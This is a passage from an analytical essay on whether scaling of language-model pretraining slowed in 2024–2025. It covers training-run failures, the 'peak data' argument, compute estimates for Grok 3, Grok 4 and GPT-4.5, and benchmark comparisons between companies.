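OpenAI declined to comment on the reports. Altman then wrote on X, "There is no wall", without addressing the claims about Orion. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company was pleased with Gemini's progress. That same week an experimental Gemini model topped a widely followed leaderboard, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised "more to come".

Anthropic referred Bloomberg to a long interview with Amodei that had come out on 11 November, two days before Bloomberg's story, so he was not replying to the story's claims about 3.5 Opus. In the interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said people had repeatedly predicted that some obstacle would stop scaling, such as poor data or models' inability to reason, and each time researchers had found a way around it or more scale had solved the problem. He thought scaling would probably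 continue but acknowledged that only "inductive inference" supported this. He also said that scaling laws are not laws of the universe, and that a shortage of data was one of the things that could derail progress.

Others in the industry spoke more readily of limits. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead work on Gemini, said that each improvement now took exponentially more effort, The Decoder reported. A power law predicts this, so his remark is consistent with a scaling law that still holds as well as with one that is failing. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, went further, telling Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). "Plateaued" is the reporters' paraphrase, and they do not explain what he had measured. They quote him directly as saying that "scaling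 the right thing matters more now than ever."

Speakers on both sides had something to gain. Lovely pointed out that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its competitors, so he would benefit if sheer scale mattered less. Platformer noted that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, but considered the company less prone to exaggeration than others.

### How large runs go wrong

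Even if every report was accurate, a disappointing run is weak evidence that a scaling law has failed. The law predicts the loss of a run that works properly, and very large runs often don't. Hu and Tong mention hardware failures, which become more likely as systems grow more complicated. Software errors can be harder to notice because the run continues but produces a worse model. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* describes several such errors, based on a conversation with one unnamed person. The mechanisms it describes are real, but its claims about particular models are hearsay.

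According to one rumour, rounding errors affected the training of GPT-4. A large run spreads the text over thousands of chips. Each chip works out how the parameters should change, and the training program adds up the results. OpenAI reportedly did these sums in a 16-bit format, in which the gaps between the available numbers widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, but it is 2 above 2,048. A program that starts at zero and adds 1 ten thousand times therefore gets stuck at 2,048, about a fifth of the correct total, because 2,049 is not available and rounds back down. (The notes give 1,024 as the sticking point, but the standard format can count in ones up to 2,048.) In training, this rounding makes many small contributions vanish.

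Other rumours are about mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called the router decides which experts process each token. If every token goes to the experts that suit it best, some experts get far too many tokens and others sit idle. Developers can even out the load by letting each expert take the tokens that match it best. But then the treatment of one word may depend on later words in the passage, because they compete for the same places. This gives the model information during training about the text it is supposed to predict. When the model is in use, the later words haven't been written yet, so it may perform worse than its training suggested. According to a rumour in the notes, this was why Llama 4, which Meta released in 2025, was underwhelming.

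Token dropping causes a similar leak. An expert that receives too many tokens drops the ones that match it least, so a later token can displace an earlier one. According to the notes, this was a problem with Gemini 2 Pro, part of the generation that reportedly disappointed Google employees in November. If so, an ordinary engineering mistake caused part of Google's trouble.

If the GPT-4 rumour is true, OpenAI fixed a faulty training run and ended up with the model that set the standard for the next two years. A company that judged scaling by the faulty version would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

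The person who wrote the notes doubted that developers would ever find all such errors, and expected new ones at each larger scale. Even if every scaling law held, these errors could keep making companies' largest runs perform worse than the formulas predict, and outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from a real plateau. A developer can tell the two apart more easily, because it can look for the fault, repeat the run at a smaller size and check whether the loss returns to the curve.

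Three companies having trouble at about the same time is stronger evidence than one, since unrelated bugs are unlikely to affect all three at once. But the timing is less striking than it seems, because people were comparing every new model to the same unusually large jump to GPT-4, and reporters who had one such story looked for others. A shared cause is also possible, and the one mentioned most often was a shortage of good text.

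### Sutskever's "peak data" argument

In December 2024, Sutskever set out the case for such a shortage at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes the central passage. The argument has two stated premises, an unstated one and a conclusion:

1. Compute keeps growing, thanks to better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters.
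2. The supply of text does not grow, because "we have but one internet".
3. Scaling up pretraining takes more of both (the unstated premise).
4. Pretraining "as we know it" will therefore end.

Sutskever compared data to fossil fuel, which people can use up but not replace. He was less clear about when data would run out. His conclusion was about the future, but Computing also quotes him as saying that "now we've run out". According to The Decoder, he warned only that the limit was approaching.

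The first premise holds for hardware, since companies were building much larger clusters in 2024. The second is roughly true. People keep writing, but the amount of text does not multiply several times a year the way training compute did for much of the previous decade.

The weaker premise is the unstated one, that improvement would stop as soon as the text ran out. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer with a fixed amount of text can still lower the loss for a while by training a larger model. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, or produce more of it.

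### How far the text would stretch

At the end of 2024, Vladimir Nesov estimated in *What o3 becomes by 2028* how much compute the available text could support. The largest training sets of disclosed size contained 15 and 18 trillion tokens. One raw collection drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held 240 trillion tokens, though much of that was junk or duplication. Nesov guessed that at least 50 trillion tokens were of some use and noted that more text existed outside Common Crawl.

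Nesov then allowed for training on the same text more than once. Researchers had compared models trained on fresh text with models trained on several passes over a smaller set, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Nesov interpreted the results as showing that five passes worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text, and that up to 15 passes were still useful.

To convert tokens into compute, Nesov assumed that the best ratio at very large scale would be about 60 tokens per parameter. This is three times Chinchilla's ratio. Meta had estimated about 40 at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the ratio rose by about 15 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. If D is the number of tokens the model sees, counting repeats, the usual approximation becomes:

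FLOP ≈ 6 × (D/60) × D = D²/10

With 50 trillion tokens and five passes, D is 250 trillion, and the limit is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The last two rows of the table are Nesov's cases, and the others apply the same formula to smaller token supplies.

| Usable text (tokens) | Passes | Tokens seen | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 1 | 15 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
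| 50 trillion | 1 | 50 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| 15 trillion | 5 | 75 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 27 |
| 50 trillion | 5 | 250 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 300 |
| 50 trillion | 15 | 750 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁸ | 2,700 |

The compute limit grows with the square of the number of usable tokens, so small disagreements about what counts as usable text lead to very different forecasts. If only 15 trillion tokens are good enough and none can be repeated, text ran out at about GPT-4's scale. Nesov's estimate of 50 trillion tokens, used for five passes, puts the limit at 300 times GPT-4's compute. He expected companies to train models with nearly that much compute in 2026, on clusters they were building in 2025. On his figures, text would run short in the second half of the decade.

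These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind them. The repetition experiments used at most about 10²² FLOP per model, several hundred thousand times less than the limit in the fourth row, and nobody had shown that a very large model tolerates repeated text as well as a smaller one does. The ratio of tokens to parameters comes from experiments of similar size. If Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter were right, every compute figure in the table would triple. Nesov's ratio is for dense models, and mixture-of-experts models may need more text for the same compute. Nesov acknowledges that the 50 trillion tokens are a guess, and the extra text is probably worse than the 15 trillion tokens that developers picked first.

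### Was text already short in 2024?

For a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, Meta's ratio implies about 44 tokens per parameter, or roughly 40 trillion training tokens. A developer with 15 trillion good tokens could reach that total in fewer than three passes, well within the range where repetition did little harm in the small experiments. The total amount of text therefore probably did not hold Orion back. Altman had similarly claimed in June 2024 that there was enough data and that the focus would shift to learning more from less of it. Hu and Tong, however, wrote that models had used up all the easily accessible data in the world. Both statements can be true if "easily accessible" means text that is good enough to use without much further work.

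The evidence for a shortage of particular kinds of data is better. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion's weakness at coding was partly due to a lack of code to train on. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a lack of variety in the data. A company can have trillions of unused tokens and still have too few good examples of the tasks its customers want the model to do.

OpenAI tried to fill the gaps with synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. The Information reported that Orion had trained partly on the output of GPT-4 and of OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1. According to one employee, this could make Orion resemble those older models in some respects. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* states that both OpenAI and Google had been disappointed with pretraining on synthetic data. The concern is reasonable, because a model that learns to predict an older model's writing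 also learns its mistakes and habits. But no company published a comparison of models trained with and without synthetic text, and the anonymous sources didn't say how OpenAI chose or checked the material. Checking matters because generated code that passes its tests, for example, can teach a model more than unchecked output. Sutskever listed synthetic data among the possible ways forward, although he called it a big challenge.

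Companies could also buy more data. OpenAI signed deals with publishers, partly in response to legal pressure over copyright, and some technology companies hired people with graduate degrees to label data in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Bloomberg described this work as slower and more expensive than scraping the web. In 2024, the shortage of good text therefore mainly meant that each further improvement in pretraining cost more than the last.

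## Grok 3: ten times the compute, and comparison across companies

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, a very large model that outsiders could test, unlike the models in the reports of late 2024. It reportedly took at least ten times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor, Grok 2, and was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 beat the other leading non-reasoning models on most tests, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5.

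Some observers took this as proof that scaling still worked, and others as a sign that it was fading. They disagreed mainly about whether Grok 3 should be compared with models from other companies, which may get more out of the same compute.

### The Memphis cluster

xAI trained Grok 3 in Memphis, Tennessee, on a cluster called Colossus. At the start of September 2024, Musk announced that its 100,000 H100s were online after 122 days of work, Fortune (2024) reported. Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, describes how the company managed this in a former Electrolux factory, with temporary generators and with Tesla batteries to absorb surges in power. Engineers had to track down mismatched firmware, cable faults and even transistors flipped by cosmic rays.

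xAI later doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI dates the larger version to 17 February 2025, the week of Grok 3's launch. The original 100,000 chips therefore probably did most of the pretraining. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* drew the same conclusion from the timing of an earlier post, in which Musk wrote that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2".

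xAI's launch statements don't make clear what the tenfold increase in compute refers to. The written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claims ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models", without naming them. At the launch event, xAI gave a factor of ten, and Musk said it could be closer to 15. Buntz took this to compare Colossus with xAI's previous supercomputer, while Erdil, in the essay for Epoch AI on the lull after GPT-4, applied it to the training compute of Grok 3 and Grok 2. A cluster ten times faster provides ten times the training compute only if the run lasts as long.

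Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 used 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Musk's factor of 10 to 15 gives 3.0 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. Erdil estimates about 3 × 10²⁶, or 14 times GPT-4's compute, while Epoch AI's database lists 4.6 × 10²⁶, or 22 times. These estimates are near the two ends of Musk's range, and both depend at least partly on what xAI chose to say.

A count of GPU-hours favours the lower end. Buntz, citing Wikipedia, gives about 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3 and 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute Meta disclosed. If xAI's chips did as much work per hour as Meta's:

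200 million ÷ 31 million × 3.8 × 10²⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

To reach 4.6 × 10²⁶ in the same number of hours, xAI's chips would have had to do nearly twice as much work per hour. They could have done so by using 8-bit numbers, or the figure of 200 million hours may be wrong.

### The non-reasoning scores

xAI published all the scores below, as percentages. The Grok 2 column comes from xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) and the others from the Grok 3 announcement. GPQA tests graduate-level science, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, SimpleQA tests recall of facts, and MMMU includes questions about images. Grok 3 mini is a smaller sibling of Grok 3.

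| Test | Grok 2 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok 3 mini | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.0 | 53.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 66.2 | 75.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.5 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 52.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 32.3 | 40.2 | 33.1 | 41.5 | 57.0 |
| SimpleQA | – | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 21.7 | 43.6 |
| MMMU | 66.1 | 69.1 | 70.4 | – | 69.4 | 73.2 |

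Grok 3 leads every row here, by a wide margin in mathematics and programming but by less than two points on MMLU-Pro. xAI's comparison also included Google's Gemini 2.0, which scored slightly higher than Grok 3 on SimpleQA, at 44.3 per cent.

Some of xAI's comparisons make Grok 3 look better than it should. GPT-4o's scores on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU are identical to the decimal in xAI's August 2024 and February 2025 tables, and in the earlier table xAI attributes them to the May 2024 release. xAI was therefore probably comparing Grok 3 with a nine-month-old version of GPT-4o. Buntz mentions a Reddit discussion in which users complained about old or incomplete data on competitors. xAI did update its figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose GPQA score rose from 59.6 per cent in the first table to 65.0 in the second. That gain, from a model update released under the same name, is about half the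 size of Grok 3's lead over the updated version.

Epoch AI's *Grok 3* lists a score of 68 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA and the one xAI also used for its reasoning results. This is about seven points below xAI's own figure. Different test settings may explain the gap, as may changes to the model, since Epoch AI's entry is for the version released in April. But the gap is large relative to the ten-point lead xAI reported over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison between the two models depends heavily on who ran the tests.

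An early version of Grok 3 also topped the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where members of the public compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Those votes came from outside xAI, but voters also reward tone and formatting, which developers adjust in post-training.

The most impressive scores at the launch came from a separate reasoning mode, Grok 3 (Think). It scored 93.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME when xAI took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. It scored 84.6 per cent on GPQA. xAI had trained this mode further with reinforcement learning, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the larger pretraining run.

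### Two readings of the same lead

*Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article about the launch, took the optimistic view that more training compute "remains a viable path" to better models. xAI was less than two years old, and a very large training run had moved it from behind the leading companies to the top of the non-reasoning rankings.

Erdil also sets out a pessimistic reading, based on the size of Grok 3's lead. Grok 3 used roughly ten times as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but its lead was much smaller. GPT-4 made 55 per cent fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on MMLU. On xAI's own figures, Grok 3 made 30 per cent fewer errors than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, 28 per cent fewer on LiveCodeBench and 9 per cent fewer on MMLU-Pro. These are different tests, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but only the 43 per cent reduction on AIME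 comes near the earlier gap.

This is evidence about falling benchmark gains, but it shows very little about whether scaling laws failed, because xAI did not publish Grok 3's loss. In a video that Buntz quotes, Musk claimed that the base model was better than Grok 2 "even without fine-tuning", but the quoted remark includes no figures.

The pessimistic reading also compares the gap between Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI made both GPT models and presumably applied what it had learned from the first to the second, whereas xAI and Anthropic had different data, methods and experience. If Anthropic was better at training models, that would have made up for part of the difference in compute.

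### Comparing Grok 3 with Grok 2

Erdil's solution was to compare models from the same company. He saw "massive differences" between Grok 2 and Grok 3, and concluded that the next base models from OpenAI and Anthropic would improve on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about as much.

The improvement was large but uneven. By xAI's figures, Grok 3 made 44 per cent fewer errors than Grok 2 on GPQA and 18 per cent fewer on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI's page compares Grok 3 with an xAI model from December 2024, apparently an updated Grok 2. The score rises from 54 to 68 per cent on GPQA Diamond, from 64 to 89 per cent on MATH Level 5 (a set of hard competition problems), and from 12 to 56 per cent on a mock AIME.

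The biggest gains were in mathematics, where a company can improve scores considerably without a larger pretraining run. On AIME, DeepSeek-V3 scored more than twice as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four times as high as GPT-4o. Buntz puts DeepSeek-V3's training time at 2.8 million GPU-hours, about a seventieth of the figure for Grok 3.

Erdil acknowledged that xAI was also catching up with its competitors in technique between the two models. He thought this made the effect of scale look slightly larger in his comparison than it was, but there are reasons to suspect that the overstatement was larger than he thought.

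Grok 3 mini scored ten points higher than Grok 2 on GPQA, more than half of the full Grok 3's improvement. It achieved more than three-quarters of the improvement on MMLU-Pro and nearly half on MMMU. If xAI trained the mini model with much less compute than Grok 3, better methods probably account for a good share of the gain. But xAI has not disclosed how much compute it used, and it may have trained the mini model on the large model's output, in which case the large run also contributed to the gain. A larger model can store more facts, and the effect of size is clearest on SimpleQA, where Grok 3 scored twice as high as Grok 3 mini.

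xAI had also improved very quickly before Grok 3. Its August 2024 table gives Grok-1.5, its previous flagship, 51.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while the small Grok-2 mini scored 72.0. A company whose small new model beats its large old one by 21 points is changing much more than the amount of compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives a more general reason for caution, estimating how efficiently 809 models turned training compute into MMLU-Pro scores. Even after accounting for the developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th to reach the same score. Specialised models and different kinds of fine-tuning contribute to this spread, so it probably overstates the differences between one company's successive flagships. Still, two models from the same company can have very different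 training recipes.

### Effective compute

Researchers use effective compute to combine differences in scale and technique into a single measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference recipe. If a new recipe matches the reference's performance with half the compute, the efficiency gain is 2, and a model trained with the new recipe has effective compute equal to twice its training compute.

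Suppose a company trains a model with ten times as much compute as a rival but has only a third of its algorithmic efficiency:

10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3

The company has an effective compute lead of 3.3 times. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, that lead reduces the reducible loss by 19 per cent, while a tenfold lead would reduce it by 34 per cent. Someone who knew only the raw compute would see a little over half the improvement they expected and might conclude that scaling was failing.

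Erdil gave essentially this explanation for Grok 3. He thought xAI was less efficient than OpenAI, Anthropic and possibly DeepSeek, and that this was why Grok 2 had not been a leading model despite using about as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 2 matters here because it is evidence of inefficiency separate from Grok 3's results, and inferring inefficiency only from the disappointing model itself would make it possible to explain away any disappointment.

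However, that evidence is weaker than Erdil suggests. By xAI's own figures, Grok 2 beat GPT-4o on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and trailed the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet available at the time by 3.6 and 0.6 points respectively. xAI may have chosen favourable tests or settings, but these scores don't suggest that it needed three times as much compute as its competitors for the same result.

The statistical evidence doesn't settle the matter either. "Secret Sauce" estimates each developer's efficiency relative to a group of small developers. Its coefficients imply factors of about 13 for xAI, 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients, so the three companies are statistically indistinguishable. The main analysis also uses rough outside estimates where figures for closed models are missing. It puts GPT-4.5's compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some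 60 times Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores.

### How fast efficiency improves

One could instead guess how many months xAI was behind its competitors and multiply by the usual rate of progress, but nobody knows this rate well. The table shows the effective lead of a company with ten times its rival's compute if its methods are six months or a year out of date.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lead if six months behind | Lead if a year behind |
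|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.1× | 5.0× |
| 3× | 5.8× | 3.3× |
| 6× | 4.1× | 1.7× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 1.0× |
| 50× | 1.4× | 0.2× |

All these rates are within the range of serious estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of two to six times a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess, which also covers post-training, is ten times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At ten times a year, being one year behind cancels out a tenfold advantage in compute.

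The main problem in measuring efficiency progress from existing models is a lack of data. Researchers need each model's compute, its release date and a score that is comparable across several years, but companies often withhold the compute, and benchmarks saturate. One common method picks a level of performance and tracks the smallest amount of compute that reaches it over time. This often leaves only a handful of points to fit a line to, and some of these lines imply absurd rates of improvement, such as 30,000 times a year.

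More elaborate statistical models need stronger assumptions. Many assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given date, which the Epoch AI article calls "clearly false" even though its author had made the same assumption in earlier work. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows the uncertainty in a single analysis. Using Meta's Llama 2 models as its reference, it estimates that efficiency grew fourfold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from one (no progress) to ten.

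A recipe's advantage can also depend on the size of the run. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations of those years from small models, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. Much of the remaining gap came from changes that help more at larger scales. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

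This means a single efficiency number may not describe a company at every scale. xAI could have matched its competitors in small trial runs and still fallen behind at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or the reverse.

### Better data and secret data

Efficiency gains can come from better training text as well as better algorithms, and an experiment published in 2026 compared the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

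They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than comparing losses, because a model predicts a test text better when that text resembles its training text. They then measured how much less compute each newer recipe or text collection needed to match an older one's score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changes to the data since 2019 had improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and changes to the model by a factor of 3.7. These factors can't be multiplied to get the combined gain. Replacing the 2019 recipe and text with the 2025 versions improved efficiency by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year.

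Grok 3's training run was tens of millions of times larger, and the balance may differ at that scale. Filtering out poor text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb mediocre text along with the good. Many changes to model design also serve mainly to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic text and material that companies buy from experts, so it may have missed some of the most valuable improvements in data.

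If data matters even half as much in the largest models, outsiders have little chance of estimating a company's efficiency. Competitors can copy a design from a published paper, but a company's training text usually stays private. xAI had not disclosed Grok 3's training data, architecture or parameter count. With the same design and number of chips, one company could have several times another's effective compute because it chose its text better. The gap is unlikely to reach the twelvefold difference between 2019 and 2025 data, since no leading company was still using 2019 data, but a factor of three is quite plausible.

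Undisclosed training data is a problem for Erdil's comparison too. According to Buntz, Musk said that xAI had trained Grok 3 on synthetic data. Without knowing how Grok 3's data differed from Grok 2's, nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the improvement came from data and how much from compute.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4

Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of the training compute for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, based on its parameters and training tokens, is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 2.5 times GPT-4's compute and only 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. Behemoth is sometimes mentioned alongside Grok 3 as a giant that failed to take the lead, but its reputation for size comes from its total number of parameters, which makes a mixture-of-experts model's training compute look larger than it is. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training, and did not release it that year.

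The re-fitted Chinchilla formula predicts that 1.4 times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 5 per cent, so most of any large improvement over Llama 3.1 would have had to come from better methods. Behemoth's failure to lead may mean that Meta's training recipe was poor or that spending so much on the model was a mistake, but it can't show what happens when a company increases compute tenfold.

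xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training run, the largest known at the time, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $490 million. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported that Grok 4 led an independent index of AI models, but only slightly. Transformer noted that it was not considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", which is close to Erdil's view of Grok 3.

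But the extra compute in Grok 4 apparently went into reinforcement learning. A slide at the launch showed that Grok 4 had about as much pretraining as Grok 3, and about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. The slide probably counted chip time rather than operations. Chips perform far fewer operations in the same time during reinforcement learning than during pretraining, because the model writes out long answers token by token. This would explain why Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 is barely higher than its estimate for Grok 3.

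If the slide was accurate, the difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4 measures the effect of more post-training on a similar amount of pretraining. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, in which case Grok 4's narrow lead would be a much worse sign for pretraining. Transformer calls that claim dubious, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are "often vague".

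## GPT-4.5: what a tenfold increase over GPT-4 bought

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, on 27 February 2025. After Grok 3, people argued about whether xAI was as good at training models as its rivals. GPT-4.5 seemed to avoid that problem because OpenAI had also made GPT-4 and could say how the two compared.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls the model the company's "largest and best model for chat yet" and an example of scaling up "unsupervised learning", by which it means pretraining. It credits the model's improvement to more compute and data, along with changes to the architecture and training method, and says that each tenfold increase in compute brings "novel capabilities". In the system card, a safety document published the same day, OpenAI (2025) is more modest, describing GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and reporting that it did worse than the reasoning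 models o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to a table by Lockwood, who annotated a transcript of OpenAI's later discussion of the model. Fortune (2025) put that at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Output tokens cost only 2.5 times as much as the original GPT-4's, which were $60 per million, but few customers made that comparison because they had been paying GPT-4o's prices for months.

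When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep offering the model through its API. About six weeks later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from the API, as the blogger Trevor Chow (tmychow) recounts.

### Estimating the compute

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, where the ends of each range are its 10th and 90th percentiles. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, the low and high ends give:

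40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 6 to 27 times GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The logarithmic midpoint is 2.6 × 10²⁶, or about 12 times. Cluster size and training duration are unlikely to both be at the low end or both at the high end, so the true figure is probably well inside the range, unless utilisation was unusual. At 30 per cent utilisation the low end falls to 0.9 × 10²⁶, and at 50 per cent the high end rises to 7.1 × 10²⁶. If OpenAI trained partly with 8-bit numbers, the total could be even higher.

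Cost figures do little to narrow this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of pretraining at around $200 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the typical rate in Epoch AI's estimates, that pays for 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But according to a footnote in the same article, GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than Grok 4, at around $500 million, which would pay for 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

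The hardware is also uncertain. Epoch AI bases its chip count on a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. But Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in the transcript Lockwood annotated that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several. He may have meant several clusters at one site. If he meant several sites, the chip count could be too low, although slower connections between sites may also have reduced utilisation.

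### Ten times what?

A tenfold increase over GPT-4 is thus a reasonable guess about the hardware, but OpenAI's statements don't make clear whether it was counting hardware alone. Employees said in the same discussion that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stands for a tenfold increase. On release day, Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen why the model wasn't called GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI can predict the gains from an order of magnitude of improvement, counting both compute and "efficiency improvements", and that this model matched what a 4.5 should be.

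If Chen was counting both together, he was describing a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is a low target for a model that came two years after GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's raw compute and algorithmic efficiency grew fourfold a year, as Chow assumes in his own calculations. Effective compute would then have grown by:

10 × 4 × 4 = 160

Under the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, a 160-fold increase in compute removes about 60 per cent of the reducible loss, and a tenfold increase removes 34 per cent. So a model could have met a tenfold target and still fallen far short of what its hardware and two years of research should have produced.

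The system card suggests a much bigger increase, describing GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x". Taken literally, that refers only to the training recipe, and combined with roughly 12 times the hardware it would mean an effective increase of over 100 times. OpenAI may have phrased it carelessly, but readers can't check the claim that GPT-4.5 was on trend without knowing how far along the trend OpenAI expected it to be.

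### What the team said about the run

Kantrowitz also asked whether returns were starting to tail off. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen said. He said OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models, and that the model performed as projected. Chen was promoting a product that day, and in the published part of the interview he didn't say what the projection was or how close the model came to it.

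Members of the team gave more detail in the recorded discussion, which Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* described in April 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary, quotes them as saying that they began the project about two years earlier and prepared for a year before starting the run. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that training began in May 2024. The preparation included several very large trial runs to test whether each planned change would still help at greater scale.

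The team was confident about scaling laws in the strict sense. One speaker called predictable test loss a defining feature of the GPT approach, and another remark was that scaling laws will "probably keep going for a long time". The team preferred to test on OpenAI's internal code, which it could be sure was not in the training data. Public test sets are less reliable for this because a model trained on most of the internet may already have seen the questions.

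This is the most direct testimony from the time about GPT-4.5's loss, and it is evidence against a scaling-law failure. But it is only testimony, as OpenAI did not publish the loss when it released the model. The team also made changes partway through the run, so it was not a clean test of a scaling law. Some changes helped more than expected, and the team found that parts of the recipe scaled differently than it had predicted.

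The team also faced the kind of faults that make large runs hard to interpret. One bug, which would have been easy to ignore, caused a crash every hundred to a thousand steps. Engineers eventually traced it to PyTorch, the software library they were using, where a simple summing function failed on a code path that few other users triggered. Fixing it also removed several problems that had seemed unrelated.

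The team was less optimistic about data. One speaker said that OpenAI's research had mostly been limited by compute up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 it was "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data. Weights & Biases quotes the team as saying that "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". The article also reports the team's estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do. At that ratio, if a person takes in 200 million tokens before adulthood, a model would need 20 trillion, about the size of the largest training sets that companies had disclosed.

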